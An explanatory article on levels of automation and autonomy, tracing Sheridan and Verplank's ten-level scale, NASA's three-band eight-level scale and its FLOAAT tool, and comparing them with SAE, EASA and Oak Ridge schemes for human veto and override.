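# Human-led, shared and computer-led levels of autonomy, and the loss of information and override at the highest levels

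## What is a level of autonomy?

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. Such a scale runs from the person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it, in which case the person may never learn what happened. Many real systems fall in between. The machine may suggest options for the person to pick from, act once the person agrees, or act first and report afterwards. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have drawn up such scales since at least the 1970s. Many of them use the term "level of automation" for the same thing.

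Strictly, automation and autonomy differ slightly in meaning. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself a job that a human used to do. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of autonomy. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover has little of when NASA engineers control it tightly. A level of autonomy usually combines the two, because it describes which parts of a task the machine can do and which it may do without human approval.

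Suppose a robot arm on an undersea vehicle has to remove a nut from a bolt and drop it into a box. A pilot on the ship above can do the whole job with a control stick and a video feed, closing the gripper on the nut, turning it, pulling to see whether it has come free, and turning it again if it hasn't.

Suppose now that the arm has a stored routine for loosening nuts. The pilot places the gripper on the right nut and presses a button. The computer turns the nut half a turn, pulls gently, measures the resistance, and repeats until the nut comes off. The pilot decided to remove this nut, but the computer decides after each turn whether it is off yet, while the pilot watches with a hand near the stop button.

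In a third version there is no pilot. The vehicle travels to the structure, inspects the bolts, picks one, removes the nut and moves on. Someone may read a log later. The physical work is the same in all three versions, but noticing, choosing and acting have moved from the person to the machine, along with control over what people are told.

### Supervisory control and the undersea robots

The second version is a simple case of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine and watches it carry them out. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines it as a process in which a human operator intermittently interacts with a computer, sending commands to whatever the computer controls and receiving feedback from it. Unlike a driver, who steers a car continuously, a supervisor gives an instruction, lets the machine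 work, looks at the result and gives another. In a text for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with the idea, says the supervisor's jobs include planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring the operation.

Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) distinguishes a monitor from a supervisor. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a temperature gauge passing a limit, and does nothing to the process until one occurs. A supervisor can also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, direct the system to a new goal, and shift manual control back and forth between person and computer from moment to moment.

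The best-known scale of levels came out of work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates from a distance. The report covered underwater search, object recovery and work with mechanical arms. The US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing an arm under supervisory control for a free-swimming submersible. According to the Center, the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control for such machines.

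Undersea vehicles without a cable were hard to control directly from the surface. The operator might have to steer using only sonar or slow-scan video, which refreshes at long intervals. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" over the slow picture to show where the vehicle was heading. In his simulations, this gave good control in conditions that otherwise made it practically impossible. Under automatic control, untethered vehicles without a crew could at the time follow only simple courses, either programmed in advance or aimed at a target.

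Full autonomy was not possible either. Sheridan and Verplank wrote, in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, that nobody yet had autonomous devices or the understanding to build them. So they looked at the range between manual control and full autonomy, where a modest computer could take over parts of a job. They expected improved computers to take over some human functions but not to make the human's share dwindle away, because the demands on other human functions would grow, as would the need for good interaction between human and computer. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains the levels as a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

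### The ten levels

The list below paraphrases the version that most later writers use, with the undersea arm as a running example.

| Level | What the computer does | The arm and the nut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | The pilot picks the nut and removes it |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen shows every bolt within reach |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three likeliest bolts |
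| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen marks one bolt |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm waits for the pilot to press "go" |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | The arm starts after ten seconds unless the pilot presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm removes the nut and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pilot has to call up the log |
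| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer judges whether the pilot needs a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The vehicle works through the bolts, and the pilot has no part in it |

The levels form a single list from low to high, but what varies between them changes along the way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much of the choosing the computer does before the person looks. It shows every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. A pilot who wants an unusual bolt can see it on the screen at level 2, but at level 4 the pilot sees one recommendation and has to know already that other bolts exist. The computer can't start anything itself at any of these three levels.

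Cummings and colleagues illustrate the difference between levels 2 and 3 with two versions of a military display for assigning missiles to missions. The operator makes the assignments in both. At level 2, the display gives detailed data on what the missiles can do and what the missions require, and the computer only filters those data. At level 3, a search algorithm narrows the possible assignments and a more graphical display presents the result.

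From level 5 upwards, the scale describes execution and what the person is told. Levels 5 and 6 determine who has the final say before the machine acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in reporting. The arm removes the same nut with the same freedom at each level, but the computer must inform the person at level 7, informs them only on request at level 8, and informs them only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer no longer takes the person into account. Cummings and colleagues place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6, which fits this reading because level 6 is the last to give the person a say before the machine acts.

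### What the one-line list leaves out

Sheridan and Verplank's table ran to three pages, and the familiar list of ten one-line levels is a later condensation of it. Beside the description of each level, the table had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows between the columns to show which step had to come before which. Both columns drew on a small set of actions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. In this table, a level is a particular way of dividing those actions between the human and the computer.

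At level 1, for example, the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action. Johnson and colleagues also redraw level 6, adding a reporting step from level 8 so that all the verbs appear. In their drawing, the human requests options and the computer gets them; the human requests a selection and the computer selects; the human approves and the computer starts; and the computer tells the human what it did if the human asks. The condensed list includes the computer's steps but omits most of the human's.

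The condensed version also changed some of the wording. In the 1978 description of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version gives the human "a restricted time to veto". An engineer could build quite different systems from those two phrases. The wording of level 1 also varies. In the condensed list the computer offers no assistance, but in the version on two reference wikis, Designing Buildings and PetroWiki, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the machine to carry out. That wording is probably closer to the original, and it suits a teleoperator better, since the pilot of an undersea arm needs a machine to turn the nut even when the human decides everything.

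The condensed version also omits the title, "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". In the original sense, a level applies to a single decision. Whether to give the nut another half turn is one decision, and which bolt to work on is another. The arm could make the first at level 8 and the second at level 5 on the same dive, so the vehicle would have no single level.

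### A level for each kind of function

Twenty-two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built that point into *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which divides a system's work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying out the action. Each kind has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each.

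For the undersea vehicle, acquisition means pointing the camera and running the sonar. Analysis means working out from the returns which bolts have corroded. The decision is which nut to remove first, and the action is removing it. One designer might automate the sonar and the analysis almost completely, leave the choice of nut to the pilot, and then let the arm turn it. Another might have the pilot search and interpret by eye while the computer chooses the order of work. The two pilots would have very different jobs, but a single number between 1 and 10 would hide that difference.

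Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. The designer first asks how a proposed combination of types and levels would affect the human operator's performance, then considers other questions, including how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. A 2003 NASA scale uses four similar functions (observe, orient, decide, act), with eight levels for each.

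### Approval, veto, override and the loop

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human does not respond. At level 5, the system acts only if the human approves, so an operator who is busy, asleep or unsure prevents the action by doing nothing. The arm, for example, holds still until the pilot presses "go". At level 6, the system acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, so the arm counts down from ten and turns unless the pilot presses "no". Cummings and colleagues describe a mode of each kind in the Patriot air-defence missile. In the semi-automatic mode, which the military calls management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In the automatic mode, called management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

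An override is the human replacing, stopping or reversing what the system does. The pilot who sees the arm twisting the wrong nut, grabs the stick and turns it back has overridden the computer. An override can come while the machine is acting or after it has finished, and it then depends on whether the action can still be stopped or undone: a nut can go back on, but a bolt that has sheared off cannot. The condensed list of ten levels mentions approval and veto but has no entry for override. (The word "veto" also turns up in the other direction. In the FAA standard it is automation that might veto a user's action.)

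People often describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act for the system to proceed, like the pilot who presses "go" for every nut. A human on the loop watches and may intervene, like the pilot with a hand near the stop button. A human out of the loop does neither, like the vehicle owner who reads the log the following week. By these definitions, the human is in the loop at levels 2 to 5 and on it at level 6. At level 7, the human is on the loop if the message arrives in time to intervene, and out of it otherwise.

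Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" more broadly, for any operator without direct, real-time control. They include operators who supervise, monitor, or accept or reject a computer's actions. Under the similar FAA standard, a user who has to give much attention to adjusting or monitoring the automation is already out of the loop of minute-to-minute operations. The pilot with a hand near the stop button, who is on the loop in the three-way usage, is out of the loop by Kaber and Endsley's definition. The three-way usage applies below, except where a source's findings concern everyone who is out of the loop in the broader sense.

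What a person in any of these positions can usefully do depends on their situation awareness. Cummings and colleagues divide this into the usual three levels, taken from the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving the important cues, comprehending the situation, and projecting how it will develop. These levels describe a state of mind and are separate from the ten above. The pilot who sees the force reading climb has perceived the cue. Comprehension is realising that the thread has jammed, and projection is expecting the bolt to snap on the next half turn, early enough to press the button.

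## What are the three bands, and what happens at each level?

The three bands come from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where engineers were working out how much of a new spacecraft's flying to hand over to computers. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) sets out eight levels for each of four kinds of function and groups the levels into three bands. In the human-primary band (levels 1 and 2), the computer is secondary. In the shared band (levels 3 to 5), the computer operates with human interaction. In the computer-primary band (levels 6 to 8), the computer operates independently, and the human has less and less access to information and ability to override the computer.

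### Why a new spacecraft needed a scale

NASA wanted the Orbital Space Plane to be able to launch, meet another craft in orbit and land without human intervention in some emergencies, and to fly with nobody aboard as a rescue vehicle. This required software that could monitor a flight, work out options, choose one and carry it out. Proud and colleagues were on the team building a prototype, SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool). The most common question was how autonomous such a system should be.

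Earlier programmes left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground. Apollo's computers were slow and short of memory, and NASA had no time to improve them before President Kennedy's deadline at the end of the 1960s. The Space Shuttle had no public deadline, but any change to how NASA flew would have cost too much, and onboard computers still had little processing power.

Many people doubted that the new vehicle needed more autonomy, because it would fly only a few short missions a year and the crew and ground controllers could handle most problems. Proud and colleagues replied that some decisions critical to the crew's survival must be made in a split second, when a computer may be faster or safer, and that an empty rescue vehicle has no crew to fall back on. They also pointed out that existing spacecraft already had some autonomy. The doubters' assumption that these spacecraft had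 none showed the need for a standard definition of autonomy and a way to measure it.

The published tests measured systems that had already been built, such as mobile robots on obstacle courses or reasoning programs in strategy games. The literature also assumed that complete autonomy was the goal for every system. But a designer deciding whether the crew or the computer should pick a landing site needs an answer for that one function before building anything.

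The team started from Sheridan's ten-level list, which shifts from choosing actions to executing them partway up, and looked for a scale that separated the two. Parasuraman and colleagues' model separates them among its four kinds of function, and the team's own analysis of the flight software produced four similar kinds. The team took the names from military strategist John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop.

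The team wanted two features of Boyd's loop. One was feedback, because a decision can prompt new observations or more analysis instead of an action. The other was implicit control, a process that runs in the background. On a spacecraft, this is the guidance, navigation and control software. It carries out its programmed commands until a person or a managing program instructs it otherwise, so SMART would never have to act on a perfectly normal flight.

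### The eight levels

The NASA functions are close to those of Parasuraman and colleagues. In the NASA scale, observing includes filtering the data, orienting produces a list of options, and deciding means ranking them. The table below paraphrases the scale from the lowest level up. The "prime" party is the one whose work counts, and a party that "shadows" stands by in case something goes wrong.

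| Level | Band | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-primary | Human alone gathers and monitors all data | Human does all analysis, prediction and interpretation | Human ranks options with no help | Human alone can execute |
| 2 | Human-primary | Human is prime; computer shadows | Human is prime analyst and interprets; computer shadows | Human does all ranking, with the computer as a tool | Human is prime; computer shadows |
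| 3 | Shared | Computer gathers and displays everything unsorted; human is prime monitor | Computer is prime analyst; human shadows and interprets | Both rank; human's ranking is prime | Computer executes after human approval |
| 4 | Shared | Computer displays everything and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts; human interprets | Both rank; computer's ranking is prime | Computer executes unless human vetoes within a preset time |
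| 5 | Shared | Computer displays only filtered data, without priorities | Computer also interprets; human shadows the interpretation | Computer ranks and displays all results with reasons | Computer executes unless human vetoes within a time that depends on context |
| 6 | Computer-primary | Computer filters and prioritises what it displays | Computer interprets; human sees all results | Computer displays a reduced set of options with reasons | Computer executes, informs human and allows override afterwards |
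| 7 | Computer-primary | Computer displays no data, only a "program functioning" flag | Computer displays results only in programmed contexts | Computer displays a reduced set without reasons | Computer executes, informs human only if context requires, and allows override afterwards |
| 8 | Computer-primary | Computer displays nothing | Computer displays no results | Computer displays no results | Computer executes and allows no human interaction |

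In the act column, the human also shadows at levels 3 to 7.

Proud and colleagues tried to keep the steps about equal in size across the four columns, but they warn that a 5 for acting doesn't have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 for orienting.

A designer can combine very different levels from the table. If deciding were set at level 7 and acting at level 3, the computer would show the crew a short list of options without reasons, then wait for someone to approve one. The crew could refuse, but would have little information for judging the options.

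### One choice at eight levels

Suppose an engine fails during a Space Shuttle launch and somebody has to choose where to land. According to NASA, a transoceanic abort had to begin between about two and a half and seven and a half minutes after liftoff, and would end at Istres in France or at Zaragoza or Morón in Spain. *Landing Operations*, a web page about the Shuttle's landing sites, lists trajectory, weather, lighting and runway condition among the factors that determined the choice. In the illustration below, all four functions move up the scale together.

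At level 1, people do everything. They read the engine data and the weather reports, work out which runways the vehicle can still reach, rank the three sites and send the command. For the Shuttle, they would have relied on a cue card prepared before the flight because, as Proud and colleagues note, a human couldn't predict each abort's limits fast enough.

At level 2, people still lead, but the computer gathers the same data and runs its own predictions as a backup. People can also use it to help rank the sites. The Shuttle worked roughly this way. A human used a program called the Abort Region Determinator to predict the limits, but chose the type of abort without the computer's help.

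At level 3, the computer collects every reading and displays them all in no particular order. It's now the main source of predictions about which sites are within reach, though a person still has to interpret them. Both the computer and the flight controller rank the sites. If the computer puts Morón first and the controller puts Zaragoza first, the controller's choice stands. The computer begins the abort once a human approves.

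At level 4, the display still shows everything, but the computer highlights the relevant readings. When the two rankings disagree, Morón now takes priority. The computer waits for a preset time, perhaps ten seconds, then starts the abort to Morón unless somebody vetoes it.

At level 5, the crew no longer sees all the data. If the computer filters out the crosswind at Istres, nobody sees it. The computer also interprets the data and does all the ranking, while a person monitors its interpretation in case of trouble. The crew can still see the full ranking and the reasons for it. The time allowed for a veto now varies with the situation, so it might be twenty seconds early in the ascent and three seconds near the end of the window.

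At level 6, the computer starts the abort to Morón and then notifies the crew. The display shows the program's highest-priority readings and perhaps two of the three sites, with reasons. A crew that prefers Zaragoza has to override an abort already under way, and by then Zaragoza may be out of reach.

At level 7, the crew no longer sees the engine and weather readings, only a flag showing that the program is running. The computer presents its analysis only in situations its programmers specified, and it gives no reasons for its short list. It reports the abort only if the context requires it. The crew can still override the computer, but only if someone realises there is something to override.

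At level 8, the computer displays nothing and accepts no input. The crew might first learn of an abort from the vehicle's motion.

Proud and colleagues give an example of how a computer could get this choice wrong. The data show that an engine will shut down in twenty seconds, and the program ranks Morón first. But the program may not have accounted for the thrust that the faulty engine will still produce in that time, or for the secondary engines that will then ignite. A human who includes both can see that Zaragoza is the better site. Once the faulty engine has shut down and the secondary engines have lit, the program also switches to Zaragoza.

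What happens in those twenty seconds depends on the level. At level 3, the controller's ranking determines the choice. At level 4, somebody has to spot the mistake and veto Morón before the time runs out, and at level 6 the abort to Morón has already begun. At level 7, the controller can't see the program's reasons, so can't tell whether it left out some thrust or has data about Zaragoza that the controller lacks.

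### Where the bands blur

The bands are approximate. Proud and colleagues say that the levels "generally" fall into three sections, and their table shows the lead passing to the computer at different levels for different functions. In orienting, the computer becomes the prime analyst at level 3, the first level of the shared band. In deciding, its ranking becomes prime at level 4, and by level 5 the human no longer does any ranking. In acting, the computer needs approval at level 3 and can proceed at levels 4 and 5 if the human does not respond. Level 6 is the first at which it acts without giving the human a chance to stop it beforehand, so the boundary between the shared and computer-primary bands fits acting best.

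The human also starts to lose information before the computer-primary band. The computer begins filtering data at observe level 5, so a person with a veto at act level 5 may be judging an action on data the computer selected. In orienting, however, the human still sees all the results at level 6, which is in the computer-primary band.

Within that band, the human loses information and the ability to override at different rates. Between levels 6 and 7, the observe column goes from a prioritised display to no data at all, while the decide column loses only the reasons. The human can override an action after execution at both levels, but can't override at all at level 8. Acting at level 7 differs from level 6 in whether the human hears about the action. The label "computer-primary" therefore covers both a crew that gets a report of every action and can override it, and a crew that gets no report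 and can do nothing.

### How NASA chose a level

To decide where a spacecraft function belonged, Proud and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for designers, programmers and operators. They modeled it on the Cooper-Harper scale and questionnaire from aircraft testing. The success of a new aircraft can depend on a test pilot's subjective opinion, and the Cooper-Harper form lets pilots explain their ratings of how the aircraft handles.

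The form has 35 questions, though the printed example for deciding functions contains 33. Users answer most of them on a five-point scale from low to high. A high answer favours autonomy on some questions and a low answer favours it on others, which makes it harder for users to steer the form towards a result they already want. A spreadsheet weights the answers and converts them into levels on the autonomy scale.

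An early version combined all the answers into one level of autonomy. The team later considered this a major flaw, because the level people will trust can differ from the level worth paying for. If the crew doesn't trust a landing-site program, it doesn't matter how capable or cheap it is. The crew might also trust a program to run fully autonomously even if building it that way would cost more than it saved. So the revised form produces a trust limit and a cost/benefit limit, and the lower one is the answer.

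Questions about trust include how well developers can design the function for every possibility before the deadline, how likely it is that a scenario nobody planned for will occur, and how familiar the output will feel. For the last question, the team drew on experience with a program called SAFM, which reduced the suitability of a landing site to a single number that users compared with 1. Users found the idea foreign and never came to trust it.

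The cost/benefit questions cover the time available, the function's importance to the safety of the vehicle and crew, the amount of code and testing, and the effect on a person's workload. Two other questions cover boredom, since people make more mistakes on mundane tasks.

Designers can build to the lower of the two limits, trust or cost/benefit, or try to raise it. For trust, this means test projects and user education; for cost/benefit, it means looking for ways to cut the cost or increase the benefit. The team saw this as a repeated process, with the limits moving during design, prototyping and testing.

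NASA had reasons to take trust in automation seriously. *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007), a master's thesis by one of the scale's three creators, describes early spacecraft on which the crew or ground controllers disabled automated functions they did not trust.

Several of the trust questions concern override. One is whether the function needs an override capability. A "yes" limits the result to levels that allow an override, and the team gives the choice of abort as an example of a likely "yes". Another is how much a person would have to understand to decide accurately when an override is necessary. In the example, a program called EVAR outputs 15 when the human expects 0.8, and the human would probably understand enough to override it.

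A third question is how well a human could come up with a solution after overriding. According to the note beside it, people who override "better have a good answer to put in its place". In the EVAR case, the person might just take the landing site off the list, or might be able to work out the right number and correct the priority table. Another question on the form is how good a mental model a human can form of the function. The team expected people to understand a list of if-then rules more easily than a neural network.

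These questions are based on the idea that an override depends on what the person using it knows. But experts answer them during design by predicting what that person will know. Nobody had to demonstrate that a controller with a given display would notice the 15 in time or have a better number ready. Proud and colleagues also do not publish the weights, so a reader can't tell how far a poor answer on human understanding would lower the final level.

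### Scores for 137 functions

The team tried the form on 137 functions of the planned vehicle. Sixteen scored 6.00 or above, and eleven of those belonged to ascent. The highest score was 6.87, for commanding the burns of the secondary engines that put the vehicle into orbit. Only one function scored below 3, which was diagnosing what a degraded system means for the mission in orbit, at 2.88. The remaining 120 scored between 3.00 and 5.94.

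The next table gives averages calculated from the published scores. Its last two columns give the number of functions for which each limit was the lower of the two. The limits were equal in two cases.

| Phase | Functions | Average trust limit | Average cost/benefit limit | Average final score | Scores of 6.00 or above | Trust lower | Cost/benefit lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 55 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3 | 39 | 15 |
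| Ascent | 23 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 11 | 21 | 2 |
| Orbit | 33 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| Entry | 26 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 1 | 16 | 10 |

Proud and colleagues attribute the high scores in ascent to a shortage of time. The averages fit that explanation, because ascent and orbit differ much more on cost/benefit, which includes the question about available time, than on trust. On cost/benefit alone, eleven functions reached level 7 or above, nine of them in ascent. No function's trust limit reached 7, so trust alone was enough to keep every function below that level.

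Different parts of one job could get very different scores. For an abort on the launch pad, monitoring scored 4.00, evaluating the situation 5.74, deciding whether to abort 5.84 and executing the abort 6.63. During entry, working out the vehicle's proximity to landing sites scored 6.00, prioritizing the sites 5.25 and selecting one 3.75. The landing-site illustration moved all four functions up together, but these scores would put a real vehicle's functions at different levels.

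Proud and colleagues say that deciding functions tend to be the least autonomous in each phase of flight, because NASA has always had humans make most of the decisions. Their scores support this only if one leaves out observing functions. Those average 4.0 both before launch and in ascent, while deciding functions average 4.9 before launch and 5.7 in ascent. Deciding functions have the lowest average of the four types only in orbit, by a few hundredths of a point. However, the columns use different baselines, so comparing scores between them may not mean much.

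Of the thirty observing functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, though they range from monitoring fuel to reading navigation rules to watching for a reason to abort on the pad. The exception, monitoring the vehicle's path during the burn that brings it out of orbit, has a limit of 3.78. Level 4 is the highest observe level at which the human sees all the information, so the pattern could mean that the team's experts would not trust a computer to hide any data from the crew. It could also be a product of the scoring formula, and the paper does not specify which.

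The orienting functions show a similar pattern. None of the 54 has a trust limit above 6.00, and thirteen have a limit of exactly 6.00. Orient level 6 is likewise the last at which the human sees all the results. A built-in cap, perhaps triggered by the question about needing an override, could explain both patterns. Without one, so many separate judgements seem unlikely to land on the same two round numbers.

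All these scores were uncalibrated, meaning the team had not yet checked that a 5 from the form corresponded to level 5 in the table. Proud and colleagues therefore say designers could not yet draw specific guidelines from the results, and should mainly use them to see which functions lean towards more autonomy than others. For example, a score of 6.63 for executing a pad abort doesn't mean the computer should act first and allow an override afterwards.

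The answers were also subjective. Proud and colleagues recommend averaging results from several users with the right mix of backgrounds, because personal biases and technical experience could affect the outcome. They report that the trial's results matched their expectations, such as higher levels of autonomy in ascent than in orbit. That is a weak check, since a form written by people who expect ascent to need more autonomy would probably reproduce that expectation.

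### FLOAAT and its test

By 2005 the form had developed into FLOAAT, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool. The 2003 version divided work between people and computers but didn't cover the division between the ground and the spacecraft. FLOAAT has a separate scale for each. Its autonomy scale runs from level 1, where the ground has complete authority, to level 5, where everything happens on board. Its automation scale runs from human to computer in eight levels and keeps the three bands from 2003, so the 2003 paper's levels of autonomy are levels of automation in FLOAAT. An astronaut flying by hand without radio contact would be at the top of the autonomy scale and the bottom of the automation scale.

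In 2005 the Johnson Space Center tried FLOAAT on the Crew Exploration Vehicle, a planned craft for trips to the International Space Station and the Moon. The study covered approach and docking with another spacecraft, and produced 21 requirements specifying who had the authority to decide. Hart then tested the tool's accuracy in his thesis at Texas A&M University by building two of the functions at the level FLOAAT recommended and checking whether they worked.

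Both were deciding functions that the Shuttle programme performed at level 2, with flight controllers using computers as tools. FLOAAT recommended level 4, at which the human and the computer both work out an answer and the computer's answer takes priority. Hart built the prototypes with fuzzy logic, a technique that turns rules containing vague terms, such as "slightly too far", into calculations.

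One prototype calculated how long a crew could delay an engine burn on the way to the space station. A late burn changes the spacecraft's path relative to the station and uses more propellant. Flight controllers found the longest acceptable delay by running a trajectory program repeatedly and checking the plots against a four-nautical-mile limit on the distance between the two craft, which took at least a few minutes. The prototype took about five seconds, and its answer was within two seconds of the longest delay the limit allowed.

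The function also recommended one of two ways to carry out the late burn, indicated how strong the recommendation was, and gave the controller the plots and figures for propellant use. Hart judged that it had reached level 4 because a controller could check the result and substitute another. He thought it could go higher once users had learned to trust it. For the time being, he wanted a human backup because the function might give bad answers if a flight was far from its expected path.

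The other prototype was meant to help decide whether to delay the burn that starts the final approach. It compared the spacecraft's predicted position with a safety boundary and a lighting boundary, and produced a severity score of up to 10. But the program needed a human to rate the quality of the navigation data. A controller bases that rating partly on things that are hard to quantify, such as how well the navigation has performed recently, or whether the spacecraft has just dumped water and the navigation solution does not yet reflect the effect. A human also had to weigh the severity score against whatever else the crew was doing. Hart put this function at level 2 overall, where the Shuttle already was, with level 4 for part of the work.

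One of the two prototypes reached the recommended level. Hart nevertheless concludes that the results confirm the recommended level as accurate, though in his abstract he calls it "reasonably accurate". He proposes that later versions of FLOAAT treat subjective inputs and outputs as a limit on automation. The 2003 form had already included a question on whether a function was an art or a science, with a note that an art should be hard to automate. Whether or not FLOAAT kept that question, it recommended level 4 for a job that depended on a controller's feel for the navigation data.

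Hart's verdict seems too generous to the tool he helped create. Even the successful prototype shows only that a computer could do that job at level 4. It doesn't show that level 4 is better than level 3 or 5, because Hart didn't compare how well controllers performed at different levels.

Chua (2013), in *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*, came closer to that kind of comparison. She included the NASA scale in a table of existing ways to divide work between people and machines, and complained that they give little guidance for specific applications. In her own experiments, including one with NASA's Astronaut Office, people chose a landing point on a simulated Moon under two different divisions of the work.

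## Do other scales draw the same lines, and are levels a sound way to design?

Most scales of autonomy have a point at which the machine takes the lead from the person. On the NASA scale, this happens between levels 5 and 6 for carrying out actions. It seems to happen later on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on large autonomous ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue that the human is effectively in control up to level 6 of that list and that the automation takes over from level 7.

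The two lines are the same, but they fall at different level numbers. On the ten-level list, the person can veto an action at level 6, and at level 7 the machine acts first and reports afterwards. Proud and colleagues spread the veto over levels 4 and 5 and have the machine act first at level 6. Their numbers are lower because they put the steps that narrow down the options in a separate column. A person supervising a "level 6" system can therefore veto an action beforehand on the ten-level list but not on Proud and colleagues' scale.

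Some other scales draw the lines differently. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, labels each of the NASA levels by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. SAE, an engineering society that sets standards for the car industry, has six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which are summarised in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has classes of AI for assistance, teaming and advanced automation, and its September 2026 wording puts a level 0 beneath them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*, a page of software documentation, grades technologies from HMT 0 to HMT 5, where HMT stands for human-machine teaming.

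Few of these schemes speak of a "lead", so the placing of the line in the table is partly interpretation.

| Scale | Human leads | Machine leads | What changes at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, in Rødseth and Wennersberg's reading | 1 to 6 | 7 to 10 | The human loses the chance to stop an action before it starts |
| NASA, act column | 1 to 5 | 6 to 8 | The same |
| NASA levels with van Tuijn and colleagues' labels | 1 to 4 (in the loop) | 5 to 7 (on the loop) and 8 (out of it) | How engaged the human has to be |
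| SAE | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | Who watches the road; who deals with a failure changes one level later |
| EASA | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | Whether the AI decides or acts automatically; real-time human intervention may end at 3 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | HMT 0 to 2 | HMT 3 to 5 | Which party the label calls primary |

### Deciding, executing, watching and dealing with failure

The same car can be classified differently on SAE's scale and NASA's, because SAE's levels depend on who is watching and who has to cope when something goes wrong, while NASA's act column depends on who starts an action. If a car on a motorway steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road, SAE would put it at level 2, where the human is still the driver. But the car makes each steering correction without asking, and the driver can only override a correction once the car has begun it. On NASA's act column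 that looks like level 6, in the computer-primary band.

At SAE level 3 the car also monitors the road under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car must handle its own failures, within the areas and weather it is designed for. The lead therefore passes from driver to car between levels 2 and 3 for monitoring, and between levels 3 and 4 for handling failures. Rødseth and Wennersberg similarly describe a scale for vessels on the Rhine, modelled on SAE's, as mainly about which functions the automation performs and what happens when it can no longer perform them.

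David Kaber, an automation researcher at North Carolina State University, thinks level 3 should involve the human more, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that SAE's 2016 taxonomy excludes active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. NASA would classify braking without the driver's approval as computer-primary acting, but SAE assigns no level for it.

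Where EASA's scale changes from human-led to computer-led depends on whether "leading" means deciding or watching. At level 1, AI supports people as they gather information, analyse it or decide. At level 2, according to EASA's account of its guidance, the system takes decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 2 is so wide that it would include both a system that waits ten seconds for a veto and one that acts at once while a controller looks on, which NASA puts in different bands. Human oversight decreases at level 3, where EASA describes the human as either remotely present or not present during the operation.

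Level 0 is unusual because it involves less contact with a person than level 1 does. It covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct interaction with the end user and no link to decision-making. Such a system might score high in NASA's observe column, since no human takes part in its work, but EASA puts it at the bottom because little depends on it. In this respect, EASA's scale reflects consequences as well as human involvement, which makes sense for a regulator. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's draft specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act, prepare the industry for levels 1 and 2.

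Oak Ridge's labels look closest to NASA's bands, with "human as primary" at HMT 2 and "machine as primary" at HMT 3. But the laboratory gives written definitions only for HMT 0 and 1. The higher levels have only a name and a short row of words, "machine, human, task" at HMT 2 and "human, machine, task" at HMT 3. Presumably the party next to the task performs it. If so, the two levels differ in who carries out the task, and a person at HMT 3 might still make every decision. The scale doesn't specify whether a human can veto an HMT 3 system.

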